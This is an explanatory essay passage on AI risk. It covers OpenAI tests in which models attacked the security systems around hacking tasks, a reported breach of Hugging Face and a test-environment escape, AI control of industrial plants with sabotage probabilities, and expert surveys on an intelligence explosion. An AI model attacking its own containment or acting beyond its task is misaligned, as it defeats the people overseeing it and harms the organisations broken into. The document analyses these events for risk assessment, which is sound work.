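OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. A model's inclinations can therefore matter as much as its abilities, and a cap that held AI at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept the worse-behaved model. However, the test comes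 from the company that was about to sell Astra, and it covers only one kind of situation. A model that behaves well in a simulated test may behave differently elsewhere.

These events show that AI on existing hardware can break into real organisations without permission, but not that it could kill thousands of people or take over a country. The models in the July breach were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, which is unusual. OpenAI believes, based on its own later tests, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. The Critical label describes what Astra can do in OpenAI's evaluations, and those abilities have not led to mass deaths or a takeover.

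OpenAI's response also gives some support to the other side, because it showed that people could still stop the machines. The company paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August while it tightened its controls. But it acted after the breach, and the decision to pause was up to the company.

### AI in charge of machinery

AI control of industry could lift the cap, as the production loop would, but it is also dangerous in itself. Owners could give AI control of their plants, intruders could seize control, or a small group of people could use AI-run industry to gain power over everyone else.

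When owners give AI control, the main risks are mistakes and dependence. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the main official guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as dams and production lines. The American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with agencies from five other countries. The American NSA (2025), a co-author, announced it on 3 December 2025.

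The agencies describe mostly limited uses of AI. Predictive models close to the machines monitor them for signs of wear or faults, while language models typically run in the business offices, on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

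This advice is sensible but not binding, and it could get harder to follow. The agencies warn that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. If nobody at a power station has run it manually for ten years, the staff may no longer be able to. Human approval can also become a formality, for example when an operator gets one recommendation a minute and has to judge 480 in an eight-hour shift. The agencies also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

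Owners may give AI some control without clearly deciding to. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore recommend contracts that require suppliers to disclose such features and let the owner switch them off.

An intruder would need no such permission. OpenAI's framework lists hacking "military or industrial systems" as one way a Critical model could lead to catastrophe. *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines even the lower "High" level to include models that give meaningful help with hacking industrial sites to cause physical effects. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

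The best public evidence on what AI could do to an industrial network comes from two simulations at the AI Security Institute. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The Decoder describes "Cooling Tower" as a simulation of an industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
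|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the early version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of the Cooling Tower simulation, so we can infer little about industrial equipment from its failure. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had yet completed the simulation, but the later version of Mythos Preview had done so by May.

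With only three successes in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks were also small and undefended, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. It faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The missing penalty makes a large difference. If an attacker succeeds 30% of the time and can try as often as it likes, five attempts give it an 83% chance of at least one success. But if defenders detect 50% of failures and shut the attacker out when they do, its chance of ever succeeding is 46%. If they detect 90%, it is 32%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for industrial sites. The AI Security Institute accepts that its results don't show how well models would do against defended systems, and it is building harder simulations that include defenders.

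AI-run industry could be dangerous even if the AI always obeyed. Governments and company owners have always needed other people's work, and those people could strike, resign or refuse an order. An owner whose mines, factories and power plants ran without workers would no longer face that check. People could still switch the AI off, but only a few would have access to the controls.

A cap on chips and power could make AI more dangerous, because when computing power is scarce, whoever controls the supply decides who can use AI. Governments might use that control to stop a dangerous project, but they might also use it to disarm their rivals or their own citizens. The argument that human control of the supply keeps AI safe holds only if the people in control can be trusted.

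### Breaking a plant and running one

A sceptic can reply that industry is a poor target for a takeover. The guidance from CISA and its partners, though meant to help owners adopt AI safely, describes much of the difficulty. Many plants have old equipment, custom-built systems and products whose data formats vary by supplier. Owners often separate the machines' network from the office network, and some equipment needs responses faster than AI can provide. Much of the work, such as replacing a worn bearing, is also manual, so an intruder couldn't do it even with control of every computer in the factory.

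This is a strong reply to the idea that AI could seize an industrial economy through the internet and use it to make more chips. It is a much weaker reply to the threat of sabotage, because a supply chain needs every essential part to work and an intruder can break it by disabling one. Suppose a supply chain depends on 50 plants, none of which has a substitute. An intruder with a 95% chance of running any one plant properly would have only about an 8% chance of keeping the whole chain going. An intruder with a 5% chance of disabling any one plant would have about a 92% chance of disabling at least one. Sabotage is still easier than control in practice, even though real plants aren't independent and many have spares or can restart within days.

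So an AI could plausibly do harm under the cap through intrusion, but it is unlikely to lift the cap that way. It is more likely to gain lasting control of production from owners who hand it over for commercial reasons. They would connect the old equipment, standardise the data and buy robots for the manual work, which would remove the obstacles that the sceptic relies on. That could take decades in old industries. It could happen sooner in new data centres and the gas plants beside them, because their owners can design them for automation from the start.

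### Four cases

The supply of chips and power may or may not be growing, and, separately, AI may or may not control industry, so there are four possible combinations. In 2026 the supply is growing, though shortages slow its growth, and AI has little direct control of industrial equipment.

| Supply of chips and power | AI control of industry | Main danger | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
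| Capped | Absent | Hacking and other misuse on existing chips, for as long as defences stay weak | Cut off power or network access, and use the plateau to improve defences |
| Capped | Present | Accidents and sabotage at physical plants, and power for whoever controls the scarce chips | Return plants to manual operation, if the staff still have the skills |
| Expanding | Absent | AI outgrows its safeguards before anyone has tested them | Pause training, or withhold chips, permits and grid connections |
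| Expanding | Present | AI, or the few people who direct it, no longer needs anyone else's work | Act before the change is complete, for example by withholding lithography machines or keeping people in charge of power plants |

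## What experts believe about a singularity

Nobody seems to have run a good poll on whether a technological singularity will happen. The closest substitute is a survey question about an intelligence explosion, which machine-learning researchers have answered since 2016. More of them doubt the argument for an explosion than accept it, and their answers barely changed between 2016 and 2023. Most other surveys and forecasts cover different questions, usually when AI will match people.

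### The question about an explosion

AI Impacts asked some respondents to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to rate the chance that the following argument was broadly correct. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The table compares their answers with those from the first survey in the series.

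| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median answer was "about even chance", and 54% of respondents chose that answer or a higher one. That share was 50% in 2016 and 53% in 2023. Only 299 people answered the question in 2023, so chance alone could move that year's figure by five or six points, and the three surveys show no clear trend.

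Between the last two of these surveys, ChatGPT came out and the respondents' median date for human-level AI became 13 years earlier. Researchers apparently didn't change their minds about what would happen after that.

The survey question is more specific than anything Good wrote, though people often describe it as a poll on his argument. A researcher who expected AI to make technological progress five times as fast, or ten times as fast but only over twenty years, should reject the argument as worded. But the word "could" makes it easier to accept. Someone might agree that the feedback loop could have this effect and still think an explosion improbable, because AI may never do nearly all research.

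Other participants in 2023 answered questions that did not use that word. They assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and estimated the chance that the rate of technological improvement would then increase dramatically, for example tenfold. The median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The median estimates that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

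The typical respondent expected a dramatic acceleration at some point after human-level AI, but not a sudden one. Much of the disagreement among these researchers is about speed. A tenfold acceleration spread over thirty years would still transform the world, but people would have far more time to adapt than after a sudden one.

AI Impacts contacted authors who published in 2022 at six leading machine-learning venues, and 15% of those with working addresses replied. Each person received a random part of the questionnaire, so few answered any one question. Because of this random assignment, the 299 are a fair sample of the people who replied, but they may differ from the people who didn't. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part, which may have attracted some people without strong views. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as authors in general, but seniority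 made little difference to how respondents judged the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

A larger problem may be that these researchers' expertise is in training models. Whether the feedback loop accelerates also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how far labour can replace experiments, and few of them study either question. Their answers are good evidence that the field has no consensus, but weaker evidence about which side is right.

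### Why dates for human-level AI don't settle it

In the fourth of these surveys, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The researchers analysed 1,580 replies after removing people invited by mistake.

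Two researchers who both predict human-level AI in 2042 may disagree completely about an explosion. One may expect AI to level off near human ability, while the other expects it to far exceed that level by 2043. An explosion could also come before human-level AI, because the software loop needs only AI that is very good at AI research. Someone could consistently expect that loop to accelerate in 2028 and machines to become better plumbers and nurses than people twenty years later.

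The dates also depend heavily on wording. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, and their date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that a similar change of wording moved the median by more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. The answers are also inconsistent, because the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task could do every occupation too. Few respondents can therefore have had a settled date in mind.

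In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. They also use a demanding definition of AGI, AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists who agree on 2050 could still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely or even possible.

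The panel has also considered scenarios closer to the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. However, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the experts had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

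A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, because people judge such things differently. That forecaster would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. The criticism is logically sound, although nobody knows how much it changes the result. The institute agreed to correct a related error, its failure to mention that the scenarios were only the best match among three.

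A median can also hide deep disagreement. When the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a handful of famous math problems) by 2040, a quarter of the experts put it at about 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

### Doubting an explosion without feeling safe

Many researchers worry about AI whether or not they expect an intelligence explosion. In the fourth survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Portfolio reports that across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. These estimates cover more than extinction, and nobody can derive them from past frequencies.

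The dangers that worried the most researchers in 2023 don't require an intelligence explosion either. AI Impacts found that 86% of those it surveyed were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, and 73% about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Researchers' doubts about an intelligence explosion are therefore poor evidence that they consider AI safe.

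### Forecasts of acceleration

A few forecasts directly address the pace of AI progress. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. With only eight experts, one participant with a different view could have changed their median noticeably. Still, neither group thought even a threefold speed-up was likely, and the AI Impacts question asked about a tenfold one.

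Some evidence since then points towards faster progress. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests, mainly because of help from AI itself. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for a doubled pace.

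Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying they could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with much of the report but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One sceptic of an explosion replied that the report left out too much. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for far more and better evidence.

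Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. Mother Jones notes that most people who fear an AI takeover still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. Kokotajlo and Cotra have studied the subject far longer than the average survey respondent. But they belong to a small community whose members read and influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent judgements would be.

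Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a more precise prediction. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he saw about a 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In *Import AI 458*, a lecture published as an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) listed such a system among his predictions for December 2028 and compared it to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head. Building a successor is only the third step of Good's argument, so Clark's forecast could be correct even if no intelligence explosion followed.

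A poll by the technology publication Cybernews in October 2026 shows how unclear "self-improvement" has become. Of 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. These figures come from Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll. Cybernews defined the term as AI contributing to a more capable version of itself that can then continue the process with little human intervention. Under this definition, a person can say that self-improvement happened years ago by stressing "contributing", or that it hasn't started by stressing "little human intervention".

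Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% in the same poll thought superintelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since 47.6% thought self-improvement already existed or would within two years, at least a sixth of the researchers must have held both views. These researchers may expect self-improvement to stall below superintelligence or to find the breakthrough. The poll is too small and its recruitment too unclear for the exact percentages to matter much.

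### Laboratories and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but in 16 of the interviews participants cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth.

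Participants raised limited computing power more often than any other constraint, in 11 interviews compared with five for data. Some saw the computing limit as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI can already generate any number of ideas.

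Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, but academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers attributed the academics' doubts to not having seen how quickly AI was improving inside the laboratories. One professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said raising such scenarios could make a person look like a crackpot. More sceptical participants said companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate, and some people at the companies acknowledged that believers were more likely to take jobs there.

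Both explanations are plausible. Company researchers probably know better how much of the work AI can do. They may not be better at predicting whether this will produce a lasting acceleration, because at the time of the interviews nobody at a laboratory had published a measurement of the feedback loop's strength.

Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers that used phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. This probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously, which makes the 16 interviews containing doubts more striking. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant exponential growth that eventually needs no human intervention. AI progress could meet that definition even if its percentage growth rate never increased.

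### What 22 researchers agreed on

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Clark. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

Their central claim is that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible through software alone, though they give no probability. They say the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but newer systems are probably approaching it. They think AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years.

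The authors are most confident that one of the obstacles they consider, diminishing returns, would not prevent an explosion. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI, above the threshold of 1. If the returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

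Neither condition is likely to hold for long, since returns should fall as software approaches its limits, and data could run short. The paper predicts that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. AI can generate its own training data for mathematics and programming, but in fields such as biology it may need slow and expensive experiments.

The authors also accept that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They worry partly because these delays could slow defences more than attacks. For example, AI might help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

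The list of authors shows that leading researchers at universities and companies consider an explosion possible enough to prepare for, but not how many of their colleagues agree, because people who disagreed had no reason to join. The paper also isn't an independent check on the modelling, because it relies on studies by three of its own authors, Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Anton Korinek. Treating it as separate evidence would count those studies twice.

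### Claims that the singularity has begun

Clark had endorsed the statement that AI had not reached the threshold for an explosion. A month later, on 17 October 2026, he told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. Clark (2026) refers to "the early stages of the singularity" in his introduction to the text of the speech in *Import AI 477*.

The two statements are compatible because they use different definitions. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Clark borrowed Vinge's idea of a time when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems, and some mathematicians expected to need months or years to work through them. This fits Clark's definition in one field, although writing papers faster than people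 can read them doesn't prove that they are correct or important.

Other executives made similar claims, often with less explanation. Elon Musk said in January that the singularity had arrived, and Sam Altman said the same in July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of "the foothills of the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January.

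In a letter to investors, the Collisons offered economic evidence that the singularity had begun on January 1, though they acknowledged that "singularity" was a vague term. The number of companies set up through Stripe more than doubled, and Stripe's median new customer earned 50% more than new customers had a year earlier. These figures suggest that AI is making it much easier to start a business, but a strong boom in any widely useful technology could produce similar numbers. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports that Stripe sent the letter while confirming that it was buying an AI company.

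Altman made his claim days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed with him. Jackson argued that escaping from a test environment was only part of what a singularity would involve. AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Altman, however, had described a gradual transformation that begins while people are still in control, so the two could agree on the facts of the attack and still disagree about whether to call this period a singularity.

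The information-systems researchers Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. Making it smarter takes another training run, which people start and which needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy.

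These facts count against the claim that current models rewrite themselves. They matter less for Good's argument, in which a machine designs a better successor and doesn't need to change itself. If AI did all the work of designing and training the next model, the loop would be complete even though each model's weights stayed fixed. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they say that people still initiate the work, but people's share of that work was shrinking in 2026.

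They also argue that machines can't "surpass" human intelligence because there is no single scale on which to compare the two. AI writes contracts better than most people but fails at things any child can do. This is a fair objection to vague talk of superintelligence, but the feedback loop requires only that AI become better at improving AI.

Altman, Musk and Clark all help run companies that sell AI and raise large amounts of money based on expectations about its future. Clark gave his speech nine days before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. These financial interests are a reason to discount what the three men say, but they don't explain all of it. Clark's earlier lecture would have been an odd way to promote a product, since he said that AI could plausibly kill everyone and that an orderly slowdown would probably be a good thing.

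### Critics of the idea and of the route

Older critics had different reasons for doubt. In the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* survey that carried Hawkins's argument, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He pointed out that people had also been able to imagine domed cities and jet-pack commuting, and that processing power alone doesn't solve every problem. This was a good reply to anyone who predicted a singularity by extending a graph of computer speeds. It is weaker now that AI does part of the research at the companies that build it, which gives at least some reason to take the self-improvement loop seriously.

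The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the idea of a singularity preposterous in 2017 and said it distracted people from more urgent problems. He worried that people would become extremely dependent on AI tools and give them too much authority. That danger resembles the danger of owners handing their plants over to AI, and it exists whether or not Dennett was right about the singularity.

Economic growth slowed around 1970 and again after the 2008 financial crisis, and the economist Robert J. Gordon saw no sign of a coming singularity in the figures. The slowdowns are evidence against Kurzweil's claim that technological change has been accelerating all along. Good's intelligence explosion would begin only once machines were doing much of the research, so past growth has little bearing on it.

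The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used to criticise Kurzweil for treating exponential growth as if it were a law of physics, though he didn't rule out a singularity in the distant future. After ChatGPT and other advances, he came to expect dramatic technological change much sooner. He changed his mind because of what AI could do, not because he had found a new argument that self-improvement would accelerate.

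Some current sceptics object mainly to the methods. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, said in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. These are largely factual disputes, although Marcus's also depends on what counts as AGI. If LeCun is right, an intelligence explosion would require a different kind of AI. Until that exists, the loop could still speed up progress in narrow fields, and AI might help to find the new method.

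Few of these people rely on limits to electricity or hardware. Hawkins does, and so did some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed. Riemer and Peter mention chips and energy mainly to show that people run the process. Allen emphasised that progress gets harder, while Modis, Russell and Norvig pointed to S-shaped curves. When researchers argue from limited resources, they usually mean computing power for experiments and seldom mention a final limit on the world's energy.

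### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known early forecasts were premature. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, and ten years later he moved the date to 2040. Both men assumed that AI research would keep up with fast improvements in hardware, but it progressed more slowly.

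Experts in recent surveys seem to have erred in the other direction, by underestimating the pace of progress. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years closer, and their date for full automation of all occupations moved 48 years closer. AI Impacts also found that researchers expected most of the 32 specific tasks in both surveys to become feasible earlier than they had a year before. Such large revisions in one year, nearly all in the same direction, suggest that the 2022 forecasts were too late.

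Over a longer period, the predicted dates have moved later and then earlier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date of around 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, based on polls from 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts' respondents gave dates about a decade or two later in 2016, but had returned to the 2040 to 2050 range by 2023. The definitions and respondents differed, so part of the movement may not reflect changes of opinion.

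These records don't measure how well anyone can predict an intelligence explosion. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about chess, translation or programming because those predictions eventually get tested, but no one has yet been able to test a prediction about how AI progress behaves once AI does most of the research. The first tests are close. Kokotajlo's forecast is for 2027, METR's participants predicted progress up to 2029, and Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2030.
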